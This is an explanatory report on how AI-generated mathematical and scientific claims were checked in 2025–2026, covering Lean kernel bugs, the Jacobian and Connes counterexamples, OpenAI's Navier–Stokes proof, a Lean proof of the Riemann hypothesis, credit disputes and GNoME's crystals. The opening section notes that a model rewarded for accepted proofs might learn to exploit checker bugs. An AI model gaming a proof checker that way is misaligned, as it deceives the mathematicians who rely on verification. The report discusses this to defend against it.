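The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", but it was bogus because it relied on a kernel bug. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later. They had a fix an hour after receiving the report.

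Lean's release notes (2026) describe a kernel bug that malicious code could have used to get any statement accepted. The exploit worked even with comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. On July 22, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

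The on-screen display can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The fault was in the code Lean uses to split up text, which is outside the kernel.

Nobody is likely to trigger the July bugs by accident, because they require code designed to exploit them. But a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to exploit such bugs even if nobody asked it to. The practical defense is to run the finished proof through several up-to-date checkers written by different people, since a false proof would have to pass all of them.

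### A counterexample anyone can check

Some mathematical results can be checked without Lean. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns functions that move points around and are built from polynomials. Take the function that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian matrix lists how fast each output changes with each input:

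| | Change with *x* | Change with *y* |
|---|---|---|
| First output, *x* + *y*² | 1 | 2*y* |
| Second output, *y* | 0 | 1 |

The determinant of this matrix is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1, whatever the values of *x* and *y*. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the original one. Here, the function that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) reverses the original function.

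Alpöge's function works in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends several different points to the same place, so it has no inverse (Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). A reader can check this by computing nine partial derivatives, multiplying out the determinant, and putting two of the points into the function. The whole counterexample is 216 characters long, according to Human Progress' *ai helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture*.

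The same example works in every higher dimension. Adding coordinates that the function leaves unchanged keeps the determinant at −2, and the function still sends the points to the same output. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

The claim is confirmed, and a reader can check it without trusting Anthropic, a referee or Lean. But few important results come with evidence short enough to check this way.

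### OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using computing that would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's customer rates for its Sol model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same Astra model, which also translated each argument into Lean.

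Astra therefore produced the arguments, helped write the papers and encoded the theorems. The kernel does not depend on Astra, but it would not detect a slight difference between the theorem Astra encoded and the one in the paper.

The audit by Sienicki and Sienicki, dated September 10, draws on 18 assessments of individual chapters. The reviewers could read the manuscripts and Lean files because OpenAI had made both public. No confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains in these assessments, but some reviewers left more work unfinished than others.

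| Chapter and subject | Assessments | What the reviewers left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere packing | 2 | Nobody rederived all the analytic estimates |
| 2. Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some steps need a specialist in representation theory |
| 3. Non-sofic groups | 2 | Conventions in cited results need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Little overlap between reviewers |
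| 5. Computing the permanent | 3 | Credit for the methods |
| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | Little overlap between reviewers |
| 7. Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps are too compressed to verify |
| 9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers | 1 | Little overlap between reviewers |
| 10. Extremal graph theory | 2 | One optimization lacks its intermediate steps |

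Chapter 8 has the least settled written proof, although its theorem has a Lean certificate and so is proved. The theorem gives the largest possible volume of a convex body whose center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major revisions because the paper doesn't explain several limiting arguments in enough detail for an outsider to check them. Neither found an error. A later paper works out which bodies reach the maximum volume, but it addresses a different problem and doesn't check OpenAI's proof.

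Critics have made mistakes too. The withdrawn objection to chapter 6 relied on a formula from which software had dropped a bar. The manuscript requires the average probability of losing the remaining games to exceed some threshold. If players lose each game 1% of the time and the threshold is 5%, the condition fails. Without the bar, the formula uses the 99% probability of winning, so the condition holds. The altered formula seemed to have a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that any account still listing the supposed error in chapter 6 as confirmed is out of date.

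Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project, contributed to it, and took part in the chapter 6 audit, and they acknowledge that they are not independent of the assessments they summarize. They also used generative AI to help write and check the article. The 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers. However, nothing suggests that OpenAI controlled the verdict, and the auditors published the reports, including their own mistake.

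Later work provides evidence that doesn't depend on the auditors. Chapter 7 is about finding the point of a lattice (a regular grid) closest to a given point. OpenAI proved that even finding an approximate answer within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the best is computationally hard, where *n* is the dimension. In a later paper, Song raised this factor to almost *n*^(1/8). OpenAI's factor reaches 10 only when *n* has about 400 digits, while Song's reaches it when *n* is around 100 million. If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. For chapter 3, two other papers used OpenAI's method to construct new non-sofic groups, which would hardly have been possible without working through it.

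The ten theorems were confirmed as true within about six weeks of the announcement. The OpenAI certificates specify Lean 4.32.0, which still had both July kernel bugs, but anyone can rerun the public files on a corrected version of Lean.

### Three counterexamples to Connes's conjecture

Connes's rigidity conjecture, the subject of chapter 4, concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group *G* gives rise to an algebra of operators, *L*(*G*), called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the algebra of the whole numbers under addition consists of the functions on a circle. Pairing each whole number with a two-position switch gives a different group, whose algebra consists of the functions on two circles. These two algebras are the same because they don't depend on how points are connected, so one can cut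 a circle in half and stretch each half into a full circle without changing the algebra.

Alain Connes conjectured that *L*(*G*) determines *G* whenever *G* is an ICC group with Kazhdan's property (T). In an ICC group, every element *g* except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements *hgh*⁻¹ for *h* in the group. Property (T) is a strong form of rigidity.

OpenAI constructed an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and all have the same algebra. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved, though a listing there isn't a check of the proof. According to the entry, the family also answers whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

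Two separate counterexamples are better evidence. In *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) constructs a pair of groups that disproves the conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this work as independent of OpenAI's project, although Zhou disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional formalization" of Zhou's counterexample. A conditional proof is complete only if the statements it assumes are also true.

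Anthropic published a third counterexample in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. The first group consists of pairs (*v*, *g*), where *v* is a list of four whole numbers and *g* is a certain kind of 4 × 4 whole-number matrix. In the second group, *g* determines another list of four whole numbers, and *v* is shifted by half of each.

The paper's argument has three main steps. First, the two groups share a large subgroup that has finite index in both. Property (T) is already established for the first group, so it carries over to the second. A separate argument shows that both are ICC. Second, the first group contains a complete copy of the matrix group that is separate from the lists, and the second does not, so they are different groups. Third, the half-shifts do not change the algebra. Undoing them requires square roots that do not exist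 in the group, but the algebra contains functions that can be used instead.

Zhou describes OpenAI's method as a "binary-carry construction", and Anthropic's proof also uses a carrying term. The two arguments may therefore be related, which would make them weaker evidence than two unconnected proofs. Even so, Zhou's work, which appeared in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, confirms that the conjecture is false, so an objection to OpenAI's argument would no longer be enough to reopen it. Zhou and Anthropic each give only a pair of groups, so OpenAI's infinite family still depends on its own proof and Lean certificate.

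### The Navier–Stokes proof and the paper that goes with it

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point after a finite time. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had a Lean certificate for the proof, which "all but guarantees its correctness". A dispute over credit had begun before the announcement, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

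OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the two, by hand and with GPT-6 Astra, and found that the Lean proof does not follow OpenAI's paper.

They explain how this can happen with a simple example. Consider the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for every *x* ≥ −1

A user gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while the left side is 1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the model's proof, but the user's proof was still wrong.

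One difference between OpenAI's paper and the Lean results is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma reverses an operation *N*, which measures how fast a function *F* changes in a particular direction. The paper bounds the size of the result and its first *m* derivatives by a constant times the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean results need the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

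The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Both proofs split *F* into waves with frequencies *k*, and reversing *N* can multiply each wave by up to a constant times 1 + |*k*|. With four extra derivatives, the paper is left with a sum of terms of size

(1 + |*k*|)⁻³

over pairs of whole numbers. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite if the power is beyond −2, so −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses −4, which costs one more derivative. The paper's bound is stronger, but *F* is smooth and has as many derivatives as anyone needs. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof to reach its conclusion.

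The second, larger difference is in the proof that a solution is unique. The paper bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean proof uses a different argument, and its bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes from place to place. Neither bound directly implies the other. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it applies at every moment, while the paper's may fail on a negligible set of times.

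The theorem is proved, and Bastounis and colleagues neither dispute that nor claim that the written proof is wrong. Their result means that a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as printed can't rely on the Lean certificate and has to check the paper's own argument.

The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one way the written proof could have been wrong. That gives a referee some reason for confidence in the written proof, though not enough to skip the review. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that we learn nothing about the written proof from a correct formal one.

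They also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all possible ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which computers provably can't solve in general. A mathematician can still check the translation of a particular theorem, but automated translation alone can't guarantee a faithful translation in every case.

OpenAI says its repository contains Lean versions of "the results presented in" its papers. This claim is confirmed for the main Navier–Stokes theorem, but qualified if "results" includes every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues expect similar differences in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have not examined it closely enough to settle the question.

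### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. This left no paper to referee, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*.

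The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no value but Lean assigns one. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes that experts had vetted this statement before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.

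Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Is the formal statement right? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On November 21, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof had passed on all four counts. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement exactly. Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

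Some mathematicians also ran their own checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the proof and put the chance of "anything fishy" at "approximately zero" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and ran each through Lean's kernel. Another proof checker, Nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein reports no errors and found that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

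Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose claim was being tested. This matters little, because Lean's kernel and nanoda produced the results, and Rubinstein published the scripts so others can repeat the checks.

The claim was confirmed about one day after Alpöge made it. The communities' statement covers only the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalized version, which extends the hypothesis to a family of related functions. Rubinstein sets out the Lean theorems for that version and explains why they match the conjecture.

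Mathematicians still have much to understand about the proof. By November 22, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide is meant to present the argument for the zeta function in the style of ordinary number theory, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. The Lean code is complete, so these gaps are in the explanation, not the proof.

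AI-written Lean proofs may be hard to read partly because they contain a lot of unnecessary material. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Intermediate claims are supposed to shorten a proof by letting it reuse a result, but they lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Alpöge's proof was not in that comparison, but a shortened version of it appeared on November 25, five days after the original.

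## Were the mathematical results as new as announced?

Most of the disputed theorems were new, but their proofs relied more on earlier work than the announcements suggested. The clearest exception came in October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that others had already solved.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. DeepMind described this as the first improvement in this setting on a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Strassen's method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

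DeepMind published the new method, so anyone can multiply it out and see that it works. Whether it was new depends on what else the method has to do. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a shortcut for combining a row *x*₁, …, *x*₄ of one matrix with a column *y*₁, …, *y*₄ of the other:

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + *x*₃*y*₃ + *x*₄*y*₄ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) + (*x*₃ + *y*₄)(*x*₄ + *y*₃) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₃*x*₄ − *y*₁*y*₂ − *y*₃*y*₄

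The two products in brackets differ for each of the 16 entries of the answer, which makes 32 multiplications. The other products each involve only one row or one column, so they need calculating only once. That adds two for each of the four rows and four columns, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46. Both methods work for complex numbers.

They can't replace Strassen's method, though, because they assume that *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂. Fast programs cut a large matrix into blocks and treat each block as a single entry, and the order in which blocks are multiplied matters. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program can apply it at five levels, which takes 48⁵ multiplications of numbers, about 10% fewer than Strassen's 49⁵.

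Even among methods that work on blocks, 48 was not a record for every kind of arithmetic. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic adapted AlphaEvolve's method to work without complex numbers.

DeepMind's qualified claim is correct for methods that work on blocks of complex numbers, and specialists would have read it that way. Other readers would have concluded that nobody had multiplied such matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but Winograd had done so 57 years earlier.

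### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős Problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems that had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces this sequence of posts.

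"Found solutions" can mean working out proofs or finding them in existing papers. Bubeck made clear in his first post that he meant existing papers, but Weil called the problems "previously unsolved," which ruled out that meaning.

Thomas Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and that "open" on his Erdős website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Bloom refuted the claim within about a week of Bubeck's first post, and he didn't need access to GPT-5 because the old papers were enough.

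Even so, Bloom, who knows these problems well, said GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". The Decoder notes that such searches are especially valuable where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms. A lab can also use them to check whether its own results are new before announcing them.

### Earlier ideas in OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI's 2026 results solved problems that were still open, so critics examined where the ideas in the proofs came from. In May Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, said they had recognized "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". Wood added that it would have been professional malpractice for a person who knew those results to leave them out (Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). One step of the proof,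 for instance, follows an earlier idea of the number theorists Michel, Soundararajan, Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

The complaints grew stronger in August. OpenAI introduced its ten results as answers to problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within about a week, specialists had objected to how the company presented two of the results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

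The first result sets an upper limit on how tightly equal balls can fill high-dimensional space. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof depends on an argument that is presented as original but first appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. He believes OpenAI is deliberately and systematically ignoring other people's work, and that this "points to research misconduct".

The second result is the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For example, the integers under addition are sofic because adding 3 behaves like moving every point on a circle of points three places along, and the circle can be large enough that no sum of interest goes all the way round. Mathematicians had wondered for years whether every group was sofic. Astra's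 key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest credits the two earlier results to its researcher Gábor Kun, one jointly with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, was less critical of OpenAI than Miller was. He thinks its mathematicians did their best in the paper to credit earlier ideas, and he blames a "big PR machine" for the announcement. He argues that the two earlier papers show that work on the problem had not stalled.

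OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Miller's complaint, however, was about credit. OpenAI promised small updates to the paper and dropped the phrase about a decade without progress. It now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

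The original phrase is partly defensible because it included the words "on the main result." Nobody had found a non-sofic group before August, so in a narrow sense there had been no progress on finding one. But most readers would have taken the phrase to mean that the field was stuck, and OpenAI evidently agreed that the wording needed changing. The novelty claim for these two results is therefore qualified.

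Miller's charge of misconduct is harder to assess, because comparing the 2016 paper with OpenAI's can't show that someone left out the citation on purpose. A model can repeat an argument from its training data without any record of its source, and the people who prepared the manuscript may not have recognized the argument.

Later papers suggest that Astra's combination of old ideas was a real advance. MathWorld lists a paper by Fournier-Facio on another non-sofic group, dated August 14, and one by Kun and Thom, dated August 20. These mathematicians knew the earlier work best but had not found a non-sofic group before OpenAI's announcement, and they published new examples less than three weeks after it.

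### Credit for the Navier–Stokes work

The credit dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem pits OpenAI against Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Comparing papers can't resolve the dispute because it concerns unpublished work.

Both proofs use a strategy called forcing. Write *u* for a fluid's velocity, *p* for its pressure and *ν* for its viscosity, and choose units in which its density is 1. The Navier–Stokes equations then say that the outside force on the fluid is

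*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∆*u*

It is easy to write down a flow *u* whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force *f* it needs. Normally *f* becomes infinite too, so we learn nothing about the fluid from the example. The hard part is finding a flow in which the enormous terms on the right cancel and leave *f* smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this strategy. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work, which OpenAI's paper also discusses. They had found examples with rough forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from several AI models, found one with a smooth force for the Euler equations, where *ν* is zero. OpenAI's system found one for the full Navier–Stokes equations. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the official statement of the prize problem allows a smooth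 outside force, so this wasn't an easier substitute.

The two sides' own accounts give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and tries its model on all the open ones |
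| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI completes the Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI chose its direction after hearing about the pair's work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after receiving that information. Buckmaster also says that Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. He says that when he threatened to make their conversations public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

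OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted the effort. The company says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it realized only later that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. It does recognize their priority for the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI's Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force, and Bubeck says the method was completely different. He acknowledges that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

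TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says the two sides had discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he withdrew it at once. No independent party has checked either account of these private talks.

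Buckmaster describes his project with Alpöge as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. Bubeck says the two admitted using Anthropic's internal models on the Euler proof. If so, Anthropic had a stake in the result whether or not it ran the project, and each side had a commercial reason to beat the other.

The similarity between the methods is weak evidence that OpenAI copied. OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, and the agents could read stored web pages. But the rumor was useful even if it contained no mathematics, because it suggested that a problem that had gone unsolved for decades could now be solved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that this was why the company tried the problem.

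Bubeck had also told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", and he says nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. That may well be true, but the staff did direct the search. According to OpenAI's own account, they added easier problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler success, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof.

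The claim to have proved the Navier–Stokes theorem first is confirmed, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not published a solution to that problem and do not say they had one. It is not settled whether their unpublished work helped OpenAI's model.

### Evidence that only OpenAI holds

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, so the material could have reached OpenAI's system. OpenAI denies that an agent or a researcher looked it up during the attempt. The model could also have learned from it in training. OpenAI considers it unlikely but "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models. Buckmaster does not claim to know that it did.

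The dates leave the possibility open, because OpenAI began training the model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough and switched to a newer version during the effort. The company's rules also leave it open. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individual users put into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and opting out protects only new conversations. Popular AI notes that business accounts are excluded by default. Only OpenAI can say what went into the training data, though Buckmaster and Alpöge can say which accounts and settings they used.

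Thom has raised the same question about the non-sofic group. He and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT, and after the August announcement he asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered the training data or been available to the model. Sellke replied that they had not. Thom now calls that answer dishonest because he thinks it dealt only with direct access. He had switched off training on his chats on June 29, which would not have covered earlier ones. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he was surprised that Astra took the same route he had, since most researchers favored another approach, but that he does not claim to have proof that the chats were used.

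The choice of route proves little, because Thom and Kun had already published papers that pointed that way. Stronger evidence would be a step in OpenAI's proof that appears in Thom's dated chats and nowhere in print. Thom can look for such a step himself, but if he found one, he would still need OpenAI's records to learn whether the model was trained on it. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge, reports Thom's point that removing a name from a chat does not remove the mathematical idea.

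OpenAI could let an outside auditor search its training data for the drafts and chats. If they were absent from the data for every version of the model used, that would settle the question about training. Finding them would not show that they had influenced the proof, because a step in a proof is hard to trace to one document among billions. The Week's *Proof* (2026), a press round-up, quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci asking whether OpenAI would "even be able to tell".

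The auditor would also need the agents' logs to check what they looked up. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but the prompts wouldn't show which stored pages the agents read. The agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems. Until someone independent examines these records, the answer "depends on believing the lab", as TNW puts it. Tufekci worries that mathematicians will stop presenting early work, which would make it even harder to establish who had an idea first.

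### Why novelty is harder to check than truth

A checker can decide whether a proof is correct using only the proof and the known results it cites. Establishing that the result is new requires showing that no earlier paper contains it, and such a paper may be in another language or use different terms. Finding one disproves the claim of novelty, but a search that finds none only makes the claim more likely.

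In DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, eight of the 13 results that correctly answered the intended question were already in the literature. If a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time, it will miss 1.6 of those eight on average. With the other five results, that leaves 6.6 that look new, of which 24% are old. A second search that is equally good and independent would reduce this to 6%. In practice, two searches tend to miss the same obscure papers, so the real figure would be higher.

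A complete solution to a famous problem is unlikely to be overlooked, because specialists would have heard of it. Earlier work on individual steps is easier to miss. Nobody had to look up whether non-sofic groups were already known, but it took experts to identify the earlier papers that Astra's construction had drawn on. A lab that searches the literature before release should therefore search for each important lemma as well as the final theorem. Labs have known since October 2025 that their own models are good at such searches.

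Specialists can recognize a known idea in new notation, but only if they can find it, and AI-written proofs can make that difficult. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the August paper on quantum games introduces its crucial step deep in the text as if it were obvious, and asks other experts whether the calculations look familiar. Specialists could answer such questions much faster if papers stated their main new idea at the start, next to the closest earlier results.

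Prompts and logs can help show how a model arrived at an idea. They can reveal that a person supplied a hint or that an agent opened a relevant paper, but not what the model remembered from training. Labs have published little of this material. OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking with its August results. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the 372 results it released in October came with their prompts. Those ten also came with what OpenAI called reasoning traces, but these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts, which can leave out the paper where the model found its idea.

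## Did the claimed discoveries in materials, biology and chip design hold up?

The record is mixed. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, passed a blind test before DeepMind announced it. Claims about new materials did worse, because specialists recognized most of the compounds they examined as known ones or slight variations of known ones. Google's claim to have matched or beaten human chip designers is still disputed after five years.

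### Confirmation without a proof checker

No program can certify an experiment the way Lean's kernel certifies a proof, because someone has to interpret what the instruments record. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks physical tests below formal proofs as a way to check an AI system's work.

Announcements use the word "discovery" for any of several stages in confirming a new material: a computer predicts that a compound is stable, a laboratory makes it and measures its structure, a second laboratory repeats the work, or an engineer finds a use for it. Repeating the calculation confirms the prediction but doesn't show that anyone can make the compound. A failed attempt to make it doesn't refute the prediction, since another recipe might work.

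Checking novelty requires a search of earlier work, as in mathematics, but chemists must also agree on when two crystals count as the same.

### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

On November 29, 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals. They called 380,000 of these the most stable and wrote that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity".

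GNoME is a neural network that predicts a crystal's energy. DeepMind's team generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to pick the promising ones. The team then calculated the energies of those crystals with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for approximating how electrons behave, and trained GNoME on the results.

A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy and the compound AB has −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Half the atoms in a proposed crystal A₃B could instead form AB, leaving the other half as pure A, with an average energy of −0.20 eV per atom. If A₃B has −0.25 eV per atom, it is stable. Chemists say it lies on the convex hull, the lower boundary of a graph of energy against composition.

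If someone then finds A₂B at −0.36 eV, A₃B is no longer stable, because three-quarters of its atoms could form A₂B, for an average of −0.27 eV. GNoME's crystals displaced one another in this way. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report that all 2.2 million were stable compared with previously known compounds, but only 381,000 remained on the hull once the team compared the crystals with each other. By the team's own calculations, more than four-fifths of the crystals in the headline are unstable. Some might still exist, as diamond does even though graphite is more stable.

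DeepMind's best evidence came from other laboratories. The team had worked from databases copied in March 2021, and 736 of its structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. One of those databases, the Materials Project, added 3,182 compositions after that date. GNoME's list contained 2,202 of them (69%), and 91% of those had the right structure. The list therefore includes many of the compounds that turn up later, but these figures don't show what share of it anyone could make, because nobody had tried to make a random sample.

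*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) was the first detailed examination of the list. The two chemists, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, needed no special access because DeepMind had published the structures. They checked whether each entry was credible, meaning that someone could make it, was more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and had any demonstrated use. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

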